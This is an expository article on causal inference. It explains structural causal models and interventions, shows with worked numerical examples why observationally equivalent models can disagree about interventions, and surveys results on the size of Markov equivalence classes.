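# Observationally equivalent causal models that disagree about interventions

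## Causal models and what it means to intervene

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the variables in a system affect one another. It can be used to compute the probabilities of what a passive observer will record and of what will happen if someone intervenes by setting a variable to a chosen value. Two causal models are observationally equivalent when they give the same probabilities for everything the observer can record, but they can still give different probabilities for the results of an intervention. Suppose health records show that people who take a vitamin fall ill less often. The records may fit equally well a model in which the vitamin protects people and one in which people with healthy habits both take vitamins and stay well. A health service that hands out free vitamins will prevent illness if the first model is right, but will waste its money if the second is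 right.

The geneticist Sewall Wright began to express causes with equations and arrow diagrams in the 1920s. Econometricians, starting with Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, worked out how to represent a policy as a change to one equation in a system. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl combined these ideas into the framework that most of the field now uses. Causal assumptions are necessary because the laws of probability do not determine how one part of a distribution should change when someone alters another part from outside. For example, *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) points out that nothing in the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases indicates whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease.

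### Equations that produce variables

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise terms. The noise stands for everything the modeller leaves out. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their running example. Let $L$ stand for a person's education and motivation, $T$ for whether the person takes part in the training (1 or 0), and $Y$ for later employment. The equations are

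$$L = f_L(\varepsilon_L), \qquad T = f_T(L, \varepsilon_T), \qquad Y = f_Y(L, T, \varepsilon_Y).$$

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, with the right-hand side producing the left but not the reverse. To simulate one person, we draw the three noise terms and then compute $L$, $T$, and $Y$ in that order. Over many simulated people, the frequencies approach the observational distribution, which is the joint probability distribution of the measured variables when nobody interferes with the system.

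The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here $L \to T$, $L \to Y$ and $T \to Y$. It shows which variables enter each equation but not the functions themselves, so many SCMs share one graph. The graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A DAG cannot represent feedback, such as the example in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014), where a warmer climate melts sea ice and the loss of reflective ice warms the climate further.

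If nobody had recorded education and motivation, $L$ would be a latent confounder, which is an unmeasured common cause of two measured variables. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that there are no latent confounders.

### Replacing one equation

Suppose the employment office stops letting people choose and enrols everybody. In Pearl's notation this is $do(T=1)$. The equation for $T$ disappears, along with its dependence on motivation, and a constant takes its place:

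$$L = f_L(\varepsilon_L), \qquad T = 1, \qquad Y = f_Y(L, 1, \varepsilon_Y).$$

The equations for $L$ and $Y$ and the distribution of the noise stay the same. The joint distribution of the altered system is called the interventional distribution, and $P(y \mid do(T=1))$ denotes the marginal distribution of $Y$ under it.

Two options can rank one way in observational data and the opposite way under intervention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where a patient's age, rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, affects both the prescription and the recovery. The physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients (age 0.8 and above) and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4. With one choice of the example's free parameter, patients on treatment 1 recover only if their age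 is below 0.2. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because they are all too old, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 do. But if the whole population were given treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 20% if everyone were given treatment 1. An analyst who had data on prescriptions and recoveries, but not ages, would wrongly recommend treatment 1.

The assumption that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged is usually called autonomy or modularity. Wang and colleagues note that it can fail. Giving a treatment may change how a patient behaves or reports the outcome, and this changes $f_Y$. Unlike $do$, a soft intervention modifies a variable's equation without cutting the variable off from its causes. Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, compare two edits to a mouse's genome. One fixes the mouse's weight at 15 grams, which is a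 do-intervention. The other is a soft intervention that lowers its weight by about 10 grams but leaves it dependent on its parents' weights.

### The truncated factorization

When a causal graph has no latent confounders, and the noise terms are independent of one another, the observational distribution splits into one factor per variable:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_{i} P(v_i \mid pa_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes ("parents") of variable $V_i$. Each factor corresponds to one equation of the SCM. Replacing the equation for $V_k$ with a constant $v$ therefore deletes one factor and touches nothing else:

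$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n \mid do(V_k = v)) = \prod_{i \neq k} P(v_i \mid pa_i) \quad \text{if } v_k = v, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is the truncated factorization. James Robins published it in 1986 as the g-formula, and other researchers later rediscovered it under other names.

For the training programme, the observational distribution is $P(l)\,P(t \mid l)\,P(y \mid t, l)$. Under $do(T=1)$ the middle factor drops out, leaving $P(l)\,P(y \mid T=1, l)$. Conditioning on $T=1$, which restricts attention to people who chose to enrol, gives $P(l \mid T=1)\,P(y \mid T=1, l)$. The two expressions differ only in how they weight the values of $L$, because motivated people are overrepresented among those who choose to enrol but not when the office decides who enrols.

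Every factor on the right-hand side comes from the observational distribution, so anyone who knows the graph can predict the effect of an action without performing it. The prediction depends on the graph, though, because a different graph may factorize the same distribution differently, and the intervention then deletes a different factor.

### Chains, forks, colliders and d-separation

A graph restricts which variables can depend on which, so it implies conditional independences in the observational distribution. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Three small patterns of arrows account for all the independences that a graph implies.

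In a chain, one variable affects another through a middle one. For example, a flat battery stops a car from starting, which makes its driver late for work, so flat batteries are correlated with lateness. But once a colleague knows that the car did not start, learning that the battery was flat does not help predict when the driver will arrive.

A fork has a common cause in the middle. Mooij and colleagues cite the correlation across countries between the numbers of breeding stork pairs and human births. Land area is an obvious common cause, since larger countries have more of both. If land area is the whole explanation, the correlation vanishes among countries of equal size.

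A collider is a variable into which two arrows run. Conditioning on a collider, by contrast, can create a dependence between causes that are otherwise independent. For example, a flat battery and a broken starter motor can each keep a car from starting, and across all cars the two faults are presumably independent. But a mechanic sees only cars that do not start, and among those, finding the battery in order makes a broken starter motor much more likely. The same dependence appears, more weakly, among drivers who arrive late, because lateness is an effect of the car's not starting.

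d-separation extends these patterns to graphs of any size. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way the arrows point. A set $C$ of variables blocks a path if either of these conditions holds:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in $C$;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any variable downstream of it is in $C$.

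If $C$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $C$ in every distribution that factorizes according to the graph.

Squires and Uhler use the example of a family of mice. Both parents may or may not have been genetically modified to weigh more. Their weights influence their offspring's weight, which influences the weight of the offspring's own young. Two paths connect the father's weight to the mother's, one with a fork at the genetic modification and the other with a collider at the offspring's weight. Without any conditioning, the fork is open, so the parents' weights are dependent. Conditioning on the modification blocks the fork, and the collider is already blocked, so the weights become independent. Conditioning on the offspring's or even the grandchild's weight as well opens the collider and makes the parents' weights dependent again.

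Such independences are testable, so they can provide evidence about a graph. They do not identify a single graph, though, because different graphs can imply the same set of independences. The chain and the fork above do, which makes them Markov equivalent.

### Identification, adjustment and positivity

A causal quantity is identifiable when any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and share the available distribution must give it the same value. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two such models that give it different values.

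The best-known positive result concerns confounding by measured variables. A back-door path from $T$ to $Y$ is a path that begins with an arrow into $T$, such as $T \leftarrow L \to Y$. It carries association without carrying any effect of $T$. A set $L$ of measured variables satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that $T$ affects. In that case

$$P(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_{l} P(y \mid t, l)\, P(l).$$

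This is the back-door adjustment formula. For the training programme it follows at once from the truncated factorization, by summing over $l$.

In an invented example, half the population is motivated, and 80% of the motivated but only 20% of the unmotivated enrol in training. Among the motivated, 70% find work with training and 60% without it; among the unmotivated, the rates are 40% and 30%. Training therefore adds ten percentage points in either group. However, 64% of those who enrol find work, against 36% of those who do not. This gap is 28 points because most of those who enrol are motivated and so more likely to find work anyway. The adjustment formula weights each group by its share of the population and gives 55% with training and 45% without, which recovers the ten-point effect.

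There are two reasons not to adjust for variables that $T$ affects. Adjusting for skills that the programme teaches, for example, would remove part of the effect under study. Adjusting for a collider, here a common effect of the training and another variable, can create a spurious association.

The formula also requires positivity, which means that every action of interest has positive probability in every recorded situation, here $P(t \mid l) > 0$ for every $l$ that occurs. The clinic violates this condition because the physician decides by age alone and never gives young patients treatment 0. Adding ages to the records would therefore not make the formula usable, because it includes the recovery rate of young patients on treatment 0, and the records contain no such patients, however many years they cover.

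### Four models of one correlation

The following example is small enough to check by hand. Two measured variables, $X$ and $Y$, are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Four SCMs are possible explanations for them. $U$ is a latent standard Gaussian variable, and the noise terms $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are Gaussian with mean 0 and independent of $U$ and of each other.

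| Model | Equation for X | Equation for Y | Variance of $N_X$ | Variance of $N_Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: X causes Y | $X = N_X$ | $Y = 0.6X + N_Y$ | 1 | 0.64 |
| B: Y causes X | $X = 0.6Y + N_X$ | $Y = N_Y$ | 0.64 | 1 |
| C: only a hidden common cause | $X = 0.75U + N_X$ | $Y = 0.8U + N_Y$ | 0.4375 | 0.36 |
| D: hidden common cause, and X lowers Y | $X = 0.9U + N_X$ | $Y = -0.2X + 0.889U + N_Y$ | 0.19 | 0.490 |

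All the equations are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, so $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian in every model. Their means, variances and covariance therefore determine their joint distribution. The means are 0, so we only need to check that both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6 in each model.

- In Model A the variance of $Y$ is $0.6^2 + 0.64 = 1$, and the covariance is $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$.
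- Model B is the mirror image of Model A, with the same arithmetic.
- In Model C the variances are $0.75^2 + 0.4375 = 1$ and $0.8^2 + 0.36 = 1$. The covariance comes entirely from $U$ and is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$.
- In Model D the variance of $X$ is $0.81 + 0.19 = 1$, and the covariance of $X$ with $U$ is 0.9. The covariance of $X$ with $Y$ is then $-0.2 + 0.889 \times 0.9 = -0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6$. The variance of $Y$ is $0.040 + 0.790 - 0.320 + 0.490 = 1$, where the negative term arises because the two influences on $Y$ pull against each other.

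So the four observational distributions are identical. (The coefficient 0.889 is 8/9, rounded.) To apply $do(X=1)$, we replace the equation for $X$ with $X = 1$ and leave the equation for $Y$ unchanged. The last column of the next table shows the result of doing the same for $do(Y=1)$.

| Model | Mean of Y when X = 1 is observed | Mean of Y under do(X=1) | Variance of Y under do(X=1) | Mean of X under do(Y=1) |
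|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | -0.2 | 1.28 | 0 |

Someone who wants a higher $Y$ should raise $X$ if Model A is true and lower it if Model D is true. Under Models B and C, changing $X$ has no effect on $Y$.

Model D is unusual because the association between $X$ and $Y$ has the opposite sign to the effect of $X$ on $Y$. Observing $X = 1$ is evidence about $U$ and raises its expected value to 0.9, which adds $0.889 \times 0.9 = 0.8$ to the expected value of $Y$. The direct effect of $X$ subtracts 0.2, leaving 0.6. Setting $X$ to 1 gives no information about $U$, so the expected value of $U$ stays at 0 and only the direct effect of $-0.2$ remains. Anyone who can measure $U$ can get the same answer from the back-door formula, which takes the slope of $Y$ on $X$ with $U$ held fixed, $-0.2$, and averages it over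 the marginal distribution of $U$.

These results don't depend on the particular numbers. Mooij and colleagues give a general method for turning a linear-Gaussian model in which $X$ causes $Y$ into one in which $Y$ causes $X$ with the same joint distribution. For models with a hidden common cause, Ilse, Forré and colleagues (2021) prove in *Combining Interventional and Observational Data Using Causal Reductions* that, when $X$ has variance 1, the variance of $Y$ under intervention equals its variance given an observed $X$ plus the squared difference between the causal and observed slopes. For Model D that is $0.64 + (-0.2 - 0.6)^2 = 1.28$, which agrees with the table. Their construction also shows that the same observed distribution is compatible with any causal slope. If the hidden variable $U$ is an exact copy of $X$, and $Y = bX + (0.6 - b)U + N_Y$ with noise variance 0.64, then the observed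 relationship is $Y = 0.6X + N_Y$ for every value of $b$, but intervening to raise $X$ by one unit changes $Y$ by $b$ on average.

More observations of $X$ and $Y$ cannot distinguish the four models, because all four assign the same probability to every possible sample. The ratio of any two models' likelihoods is exactly 1 at every sample size, so a Bayesian who starts out thinking Model A is twice as probable as Model D will still think so after seeing the data. More generally, *Interventional Score Geometry for Causal Inference* (Eslami, 2026) shows that anything computed from the joint density alone takes the same value in every model that shares the density. This includes every statistical test and every learning algorithm whose only input is samples from that density. As Pearl observes, sensitivity to causal assumptions does not shrink as the sample grows, unlike ordinary statistical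 uncertainty. The problem is not limited to the Gaussian case. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* establishes that observational data virtually always leave interventional questions open.

Separating the models requires experimental data. An experiment that sets $X$ distinguishes A and D from each other and from B and C. It cannot distinguish B from C, because $Y$ has the same distribution under $do(X=1)$ in both. Distinguishing those two requires an experiment that sets $Y$ and observes $X$.

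Even then the experimenter must be able to say which physical action amounts to $do(X=1)$, which is harder than it sounds. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue about two correlated Gaussian quantities, here called $V$ and $W$. Sofia is sure that $V$ causes $W$, and predicts that forcing $W$ to equal 5 will not affect $V$. Omar does something that brings $W$ to 5, but $V$ ends up stuck at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $V$ as well, and tells him to try again without disturbing it. When a later attempt does not affect $V$, she declares her theory confirmed. But she counts an action as setting $W$ only if $V$ keeps its distribution, so her prediction could not have failed even if $W$ caused $V$.

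Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under a circular reading of this kind, every causal model that fits the observational distribution passes every experimental test. No experiment could then refute any of Models A to D. They also show that no rule for matching actions to interventions can have all of four desirable properties and still avoid the circle. In practice, an experimental protocol specifies beforehand which procedure counts as setting $X$, such as using a random-number generator to control a dial, and the experimenter then accepts whatever happens to $Y$.

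## When causal graphs imply the same conditional independences

The chain and the fork belong to the same Markov equivalence class, the set of all causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. A class can contain a single graph or millions. For now, we assume no unmeasured common causes (causal sufficiency), no feedback, and faithfulness, which means that every independence in the distribution follows from the graph rather than from effects that cancel out.

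### Same skeleton, same v-structures

To decide whether two DAGs are Markov equivalent, it is enough to compare their skeletons and their v-structures. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that the graphs are equivalent when both features match, and not otherwise. A graph's skeleton is what remains when every arrow becomes a plain line. A v-structure is a pair of arrows $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$ where no arrow joins $X$ and $Y$ in either direction. Checking these two features is faster than listing all the independences that two large graphs imply.

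The skeletons must match because the conditional independences determine the skeleton. An arrow between two variables is a path with no intermediate variables, so no conditioning set can block it. If two variables are not adjacent, some set d-separates them, and Verma and Pearl show that the union of their direct causes is one such set. So two variables are adjacent exactly when they stay dependent whatever else we condition on.

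The v-structures must match for a similar reason. Suppose $C$ is adjacent to both $A$ and $B$, but $A$ and $B$ are not adjacent to each other. If $C$ is a collider, conditioning on it opens the path between $A$ and $B$ through $C$, so no set that separates them can contain $C$. If $C$ is the middle of a chain or a fork, conditioning on $C$ is the only way to block that path, so every separating set contains $C$. Checking whether any one separating set contains $C$ therefore shows whether $C$ is a collider.

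When $A$ and $B$ are adjacent, no set separates them, so this check cannot be used. That is why a collider whose two causes are adjacent does not count as a v-structure, and why its arrows can point differently in equivalent graphs. To prove that the two conditions are also sufficient, Verma and Pearl show by induction that every open path in one graph has a corresponding open path in the other.

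### Three graphs that fit the same records

The graphs $X \to Y \to Z$, $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$ and $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$ have the same skeleton and no v-structures. Each implies that $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$, and implies no other independence.

In an invented example, the three variables record whether three genes are active in a cell (1) or inactive (0). Suppose first that $X \to Y \to Z$ is the true graph. Gene $X$ is active in half of all cells. Gene $Y$ is active in 80% of cells where $X$ is active and in 20% of the others. Gene $Z$ is active in 90% of cells where $Y$ is active and in 30% of the others. These five numbers determine the joint distribution, and Bayes' rule converts them into five numbers for either of the other graphs:

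- For $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$, gene $Y$ is active in 50% of cells. $X$ is active in 80% of cells with $Y$ active and 20% of the rest, and $Z$ in 90% and 30%.
- For $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$, gene $Z$ is active in 60% of cells. $Y$ is active in 75% of cells with $Z$ active and 12.5% of the rest, and $X$ depends on $Y$ as in the fork.

For any combination of active and inactive genes, all three models give the same probability, but they predict different results when a biologist switches a gene on.

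| Graph | P(Z=1) under do(X=1) | P(Z=1) under do(Y=1) | P(X=1) under do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Switching on $X$ helps activate $Z$ only if the first graph is true, and switching on $Y$ doesn't help if the last graph is true.

The collider $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$ has the same skeleton but cannot fit these records, because it implies that $X$ and $Z$ are independent. In the records, $Z$ is active in 78% of the cells where $X$ is active and in 42% of the others.

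### Reversing one arrow at a time

Bayes' rule works this way for graphs of any size. In *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, Chickering (1995) calls an arrow $x \to y$ covered if the only direct causes of $y$ are $x$ and all the direct causes of $x$. He proves that reversing a single arrow produces an equivalent DAG if and only if the arrow is covered.

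An uncovered arrow $x \to y$ cannot be reversed on its own. Suppose first that $y$ has another cause $z$ that is not a cause of $x$. If $z$ and $x$ are not adjacent, reversing the arrow destroys the v-structure $x \to y \leftarrow z$. If $x$ causes $z$, reversing it creates the cycle $y \to x \to z \to y$. If $y$ has no such cause, then $x$ has a cause $w$ that does not cause $y$, and reversing the arrow creates a new v-structure, $w \to x \leftarrow y$.

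In the chain $X \to Y \to Z$, the arrow $X \to Y$ is covered, because $X$ has no causes and $Y$'s only cause is $X$. Reversing it gives the fork. The arrow $Y \to Z$ is not covered in the chain, because $Y$ has a cause that $Z$ lacks, and reversing it would produce the collider. But in the fork $Y$ has no causes, so $Y \to Z$ is covered, and reversing it gives the chain $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$. Chickering shows that reversing one covered arrow at a time can turn any graph into any equivalent graph. Every graph along the way is in the same class, and the number of reversals equals the number of arrows on which the two graphs differ.

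This also explains why equivalent graphs fit exactly the same distributions when the mechanisms are unrestricted. Let $pa$ stand for the values of the causes that $x$ and $y$ share. Reversing a covered arrow replaces two factors of the joint distribution with two others that have the same product:

$$P(x \mid pa)\,P(y \mid x, pa) = P(x, y \mid pa) = P(y \mid pa)\,P(x \mid y, pa).$$

Every other factor stays the same, so a distribution that factorizes according to one graph also factorizes according to the next, and we can reach every graph in the class by repeating the step. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, define Markov equivalence in these terms, calling two graphs equivalent if exactly the same strictly positive densities factorize according to each.

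The argument holds only if the modeller allows the new factors as mechanisms. This condition is always met for discrete variables with arbitrary probability tables. It is also met in linear-Gaussian models, because conditioning within a joint Gaussian distribution always yields a linear equation with Gaussian noise. Ghassami, Yang and colleagues prove in *Characterizing Distribution Equivalence and Structure Learning for Cyclic and Acyclic Directed Graphs* (2019) that two linear-Gaussian DAGs can generate the same set of distributions exactly when they are Markov equivalent. In linear models with non-Gaussian noise, however, two graphs can imply the same independences and still generate different sets of distributions (*Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis*, 2008).

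Many programs that learn graphs from data score each candidate and keep the best. Popular scores such as AIC and BIC reward a graph for the likelihood of the data under its best-fitting parameters and penalize it for the number of parameters. Chickering shows that for discrete variables, all graphs in an equivalence class have the same number of parameters. Their best likelihoods are also equal, so AIC and BIC give them equal scores, as do two versions of the minimum description length score.

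### When v-structures force other arrows

Some equivalence classes contain only one graph, such as $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$ with a further arrow $Z \to W$. The car with two possible faults has this structure if $X$ is a flat battery, $Y$ is a broken starter motor, $Z$ is the car failing to start and $W$ is the driver arriving late.

Suppose an analyst has a large file with these four columns but doesn't know what they mean. She could recover the whole graph as follows.

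1. She looks for separating sets. $X$ and $Y$ are independent without any conditioning. $W$ is independent of $X$ given $Z$, and also independent of $Y$ given $Z$. The other three pairs stay dependent whatever she conditions on, so the skeleton has three lines, $X - Z$, $Y - Z$ and $Z - W$.
2. She looks for v-structures. The set that separates $X$ from $Y$ is empty, so it does not contain $Z$, and $Z$ must be a collider between them. This gives $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$.
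3. The line $Z - W$ remains. If it pointed towards $Z$, then $X \to Z \leftarrow W$ would be a v-structure too, and $X$ and $W$ would be independent without conditioning. They are not, so the arrow must be $Z \to W$.

Once the whole graph is determined, the truncated factorization gives the result of every intervention. For example, $P(w \mid do(z)) = P(w \mid z)$, so the analyst can predict from the file alone how much lateness a breakdown service would prevent. If the file had contained only $Z$ and $W$, she would have found a correlation but couldn't have determined its direction. The records of two causes of $Z$ allow her to identify the effect of $Z$ on $W$.

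Step 3 uses the first of a set of rules in Meek (1995), *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*. The rules start from a skeleton on which only the v-structures have arrowheads, and direct a plain line whenever the opposite direction would create a new v-structure or a cycle.

- **Rule 1.** If $A \to B$ and $B - C$, and $A$ and $C$ are not adjacent, then $B \to C$. The opposite arrow would create a v-structure at $B$.
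- **Rule 2.** If $A \to B \to C$ and $A - C$, then $A \to C$. The opposite arrow would close a cycle.
- **Rule 3.** If $A$ has plain lines to $B$, $C$ and $D$, if $C \to B$ and $D \to B$, and if $C$ and $D$ are not adjacent, then $A \to B$. With $B \to A$ instead, avoiding a cycle would require both $C \to A$ and $D \to A$, and these two arrows would form a new v-structure at $A$.

Meek proves that repeating the three rules until none applies finds every arrow shared by all graphs in the class. For each line left undirected, one member of the class has the arrow in one direction and another has it in the other. A fourth rule is necessary only when the analyst adds background knowledge, such as the fact that one variable cannot cause another.

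The result is the CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph), which represents a Markov equivalence class. An edge is an arrow if it has the same direction in every graph in the class, and a plain line otherwise. The CPDAG is $X - Y - Z$ for the three gene models and the causal graph itself for the car.

We cannot always choose the directions of the plain lines in a CPDAG independently. We can direct the two lines in $X - Y - Z$ in four ways, but one of these gives a collider, which belongs to another class. If we delete all the arrows from a CPDAG, the plain lines fall into separate pieces. We can direct each piece independently of the others, provided that no cycle or new v-structure appears inside it, so the size of the class is the product of the number of ways to direct each piece. Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling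 Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications*, give an example with six variables. One piece is a row of three variables, with three permissible orientations, and the other is a pair, with two, so the class has six members.

A single large piece used to make counting difficult, because every known algorithm took exponential time in the worst case. The algorithm of Wienöbst and colleagues runs in time that grows only as the fourth power of the number of variables. It can also be adapted to draw members of the class at random with equal probability, so an analyst can see how a conclusion varies across a class too large to list. When background knowledge fixes some of the arrows, however, counting the members that agree with them is #P-hard in general. This means that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large family of counting problems that most computer scientists believe to be intractable.

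### The size of a class when all graphs count equally

The 25 DAGs on three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes. The graph with no arrows is alone in its class. A single arrow can join any of three pairs, in either direction, which makes three classes of two. With two arrows, one variable must be in the middle, and each choice of middle variable gives one class of three (two chains and a fork) and one class containing only a collider. The six acyclic graphs with arrows between all three pairs form a single class.

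The triangle is a complete graph, meaning that every pair of variables is adjacent. A complete graph implies no independences and has no v-structures, so every way of directing its lines without a cycle is equivalent. Each way corresponds to one ordering of the variables from first cause to last effect, so the equivalence class of a complete graph on $n$ variables has $n!$ members, or 3,628,800 for ten variables.

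Classes that large are rare. Gillispie and Perlman (2001), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, wrote a program that took one skeleton at a time, generated all its acyclic orientations and sorted them by their v-structures. The run for ten variables took more than 2,200 hours of computing.

| Variables | Classes | Classes per graph | Mean class size | Classes with one member |
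|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 11 | 0.440 | 2.27 | 36% |
| 4 | 185 | 0.341 | 2.94 | 32% |
| 6 | 1,067,825 | 0.282 | 3.54 | 29% |
| 8 | 212,133,402,500 | 0.271 | 3.69 | 28% |
| 10 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.268 | 3.73 | 28% |

The ratio of classes to graphs seems to be levelling off at about 0.267. With ten variables, 99% of the classes have 24 members or fewer.

The mean of 3.73 weights every class equally. An average over graphs gives larger classes more weight, so it better estimates how many graphs are in the true graph's class. For three variables, the average over classes is $25/11 \approx 2.3$, while the average over graphs is $79/25 \approx 3.2$. For ten variables, more than a quarter of the classes have a single member, but these classes contain only about 7% of the graphs.

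Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes of Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, prove that the expected size of a uniformly random DAG's equivalence class stays below a fixed bound for any number of variables. They also prove that as the number of variables grows, the ratio of classes to graphs converges to a positive constant, as expected from the enumeration, and the probability that a random DAG is the only member of its class does not shrink to zero.

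This apparent good news for learning causes from observation depends on what a uniformly random graph looks like. Dense graphs vastly outnumber sparse ones, so a uniform draw almost always produces a dense one. Half of Gillispie and Perlman's classes for ten variables have at least 25 of the 45 possible lines. If their formula for the median continues to hold, a typical class for 100 variables has about 2,500 lines, so each variable is adjacent to about fifty others.

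Density fixes the direction of most arrows. An arrow $x \to y$ is covered only if every earlier variable is a cause of both $x$ and $y$ or of neither. If each possible arrow is present with probability one half, each earlier variable meets this condition about half the time. With twenty earlier variables, the chance that all of them meet it is roughly one in a million, so only arrows near the beginning of the causal order have much chance of being reversible.

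### Sparse graphs

Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, expect useful models of the real world to be sparse, with few direct causes and effects per variable. Many programs for learning graphs, they note, also work best on sparse ones. They therefore study random graphs of adjustable density, including each possible arrow with probability $p$ and starting again if the result contains a cycle. Setting $p = 1/2$ gives the uniform distribution over acyclic graphs, and a smaller $p$ gives sparser graphs.

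Their argument uses variables with only one cause. Suppose $v$ has no causes, and $w$ has no cause except $v$. Then the arrow $v \to w$ is covered, so we can reverse it. Now suppose a graph contains $m$ covered arrows, no two of which share a variable (a matching, in graph theory). Reversing one of them changes the direct causes of only its own two endpoints, so the others remain covered. We can choose each arrow's direction separately, so the class has at least $2^m$ members. For instance, ten separate pairs of variables, each pair joined by an arrow, have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equivalent graphs.

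In dense graphs such arrows are scarce, but in sparse ones they are common. Jahn and colleagues prove that, for $p$ from $6/n$ up to somewhat less than $1/\log n$, a random graph on $n$ variables has, with probability approaching 1, a class of size at least

$$2^{\,c\,\frac{1/p}{\log^2(1/p)}}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. If $p$ is proportional to $1/n$, so that the average number of neighbours stays the same as the graph grows, the exponent grows as $n / \log^2 n$. That is almost exponential growth, where Schmid and Sly found none.

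The theorem describes very large graphs, and the authors call for numerical studies of small ones. Their proof guarantees a matching of at least $(1/p) / (16e^5 \log^2(1/p))$ arrows. For a million variables and $p = 6/n$, this is about half an arrow, so the proof does not guarantee even one reversible arrow. Actual equivalence classes are probably much larger than the guarantee implies, but a biologist studying 200 genes cannot use the theorem to estimate how many graphs to expect.

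Simulations give a better idea of practical sizes. He, Jia and Yu (2012), in *Reversible MCMC on Markov equivalence classes of sparse directed acyclic graphs*, sampled classes with 100 to 1,000 variables, capping the number of lines at 1.2, 1.5 or 3 times the number of variables. In the median class, about 92% of the lines had a fixed direction at the lowest cap, 95% at the middle one and 98% at the highest. The pieces made of plain lines were small. With 1,000 variables and the cap at 1.5, the largest piece typically contained 7 variables, but there were about 40 pieces, and their number grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

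Classes can be enormous even with these figures. Each piece has at least two orientations, so 40 pieces give at least $2^{40}$ equivalent graphs, more than a trillion, even though these graphs agree on about 95% of their arrows. The size of a class is therefore a poor guide to how much remains unknown about any particular effect. It matters more whether plain lines lie close to the variable someone intends to change.

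The simulations may still be somewhat optimistic, because He and colleagues gave every class the same weight. Jahn and colleagues instead sampled individual graphs, which favours large classes. A randomly chosen sparse graph probably leaves more arrows undetermined than a randomly chosen sparse class.

### Hidden causes and feedback

Real systems also tend to violate the assumptions of no latent confounders and no cycles. Ghassami and colleagues argue that most real causal systems contain feedback loops, because a system generally needs feedback to remain stable despite noise. Analysts can seldom be sure they have measured every common cause. Jahn and colleagues show that relaxing either assumption makes equivalence classes exponentially large on average, even when the graphs are dense.

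For hidden causes, their proof uses a pattern of three variables. Suppose a lottery decides who is offered a place in a training programme, attending the programme affects later employment, and unrecorded motivation affects both attendance and employment. Winning the lottery might also affect employment directly, perhaps by raising a person's confidence. Adding this direct arrow to the graph does not change any independence, because another path between the lottery and employment is always open. Without conditioning on attendance, the open path is the chain from the lottery through attendance to employment. Conditioning on attendance blocks that chain, but attendance is also a collider, so conditioning on it connects the lottery to employment through motivation.

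Equivalent graphs with hidden causes can therefore have different skeletons. Jahn and colleagues generate random graphs of this kind by drawing a uniformly random DAG and giving each pair of variables a hidden common cause with probability one half. The three-variable pattern then occurs so often that the expected size of a class is at least $2^{cn^2}$ for some constant $c > 0$. No bound could grow much faster, because there are only $2^{O(n^2)}$ such graphs.

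In a graph with feedback, the conditional independences don't determine the direction of a loop. Suppose $A$ affects $B$, $B$ affects $C$, and $C$ affects $A$. Jahn and colleagues prove that we can reverse all three arrows without changing the independences, as long as we also redirect any arrows that enter the loop from outside. For example, an outside cause of $B$ becomes a cause of $A$, the variable that came before $B$ in the original loop. The same construction works for longer loops, so if a graph has $k$ disjoint loops of three or more variables, its equivalence class contains at least $2^k$ graphs. For a uniformly random directed graph on $n$ variables, the expected size of the class is at least exponential in $n$.

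How much this matters in practice is harder to judge than in the sparse case, because both results concern uniformly random graphs, which are again very dense. In one, half of all pairs of variables have a hidden common cause, and in the other, half of all possible arrows are present. A realistic model would have far fewer of either, though a single lottery pattern or loop is enough to create an ambiguity.

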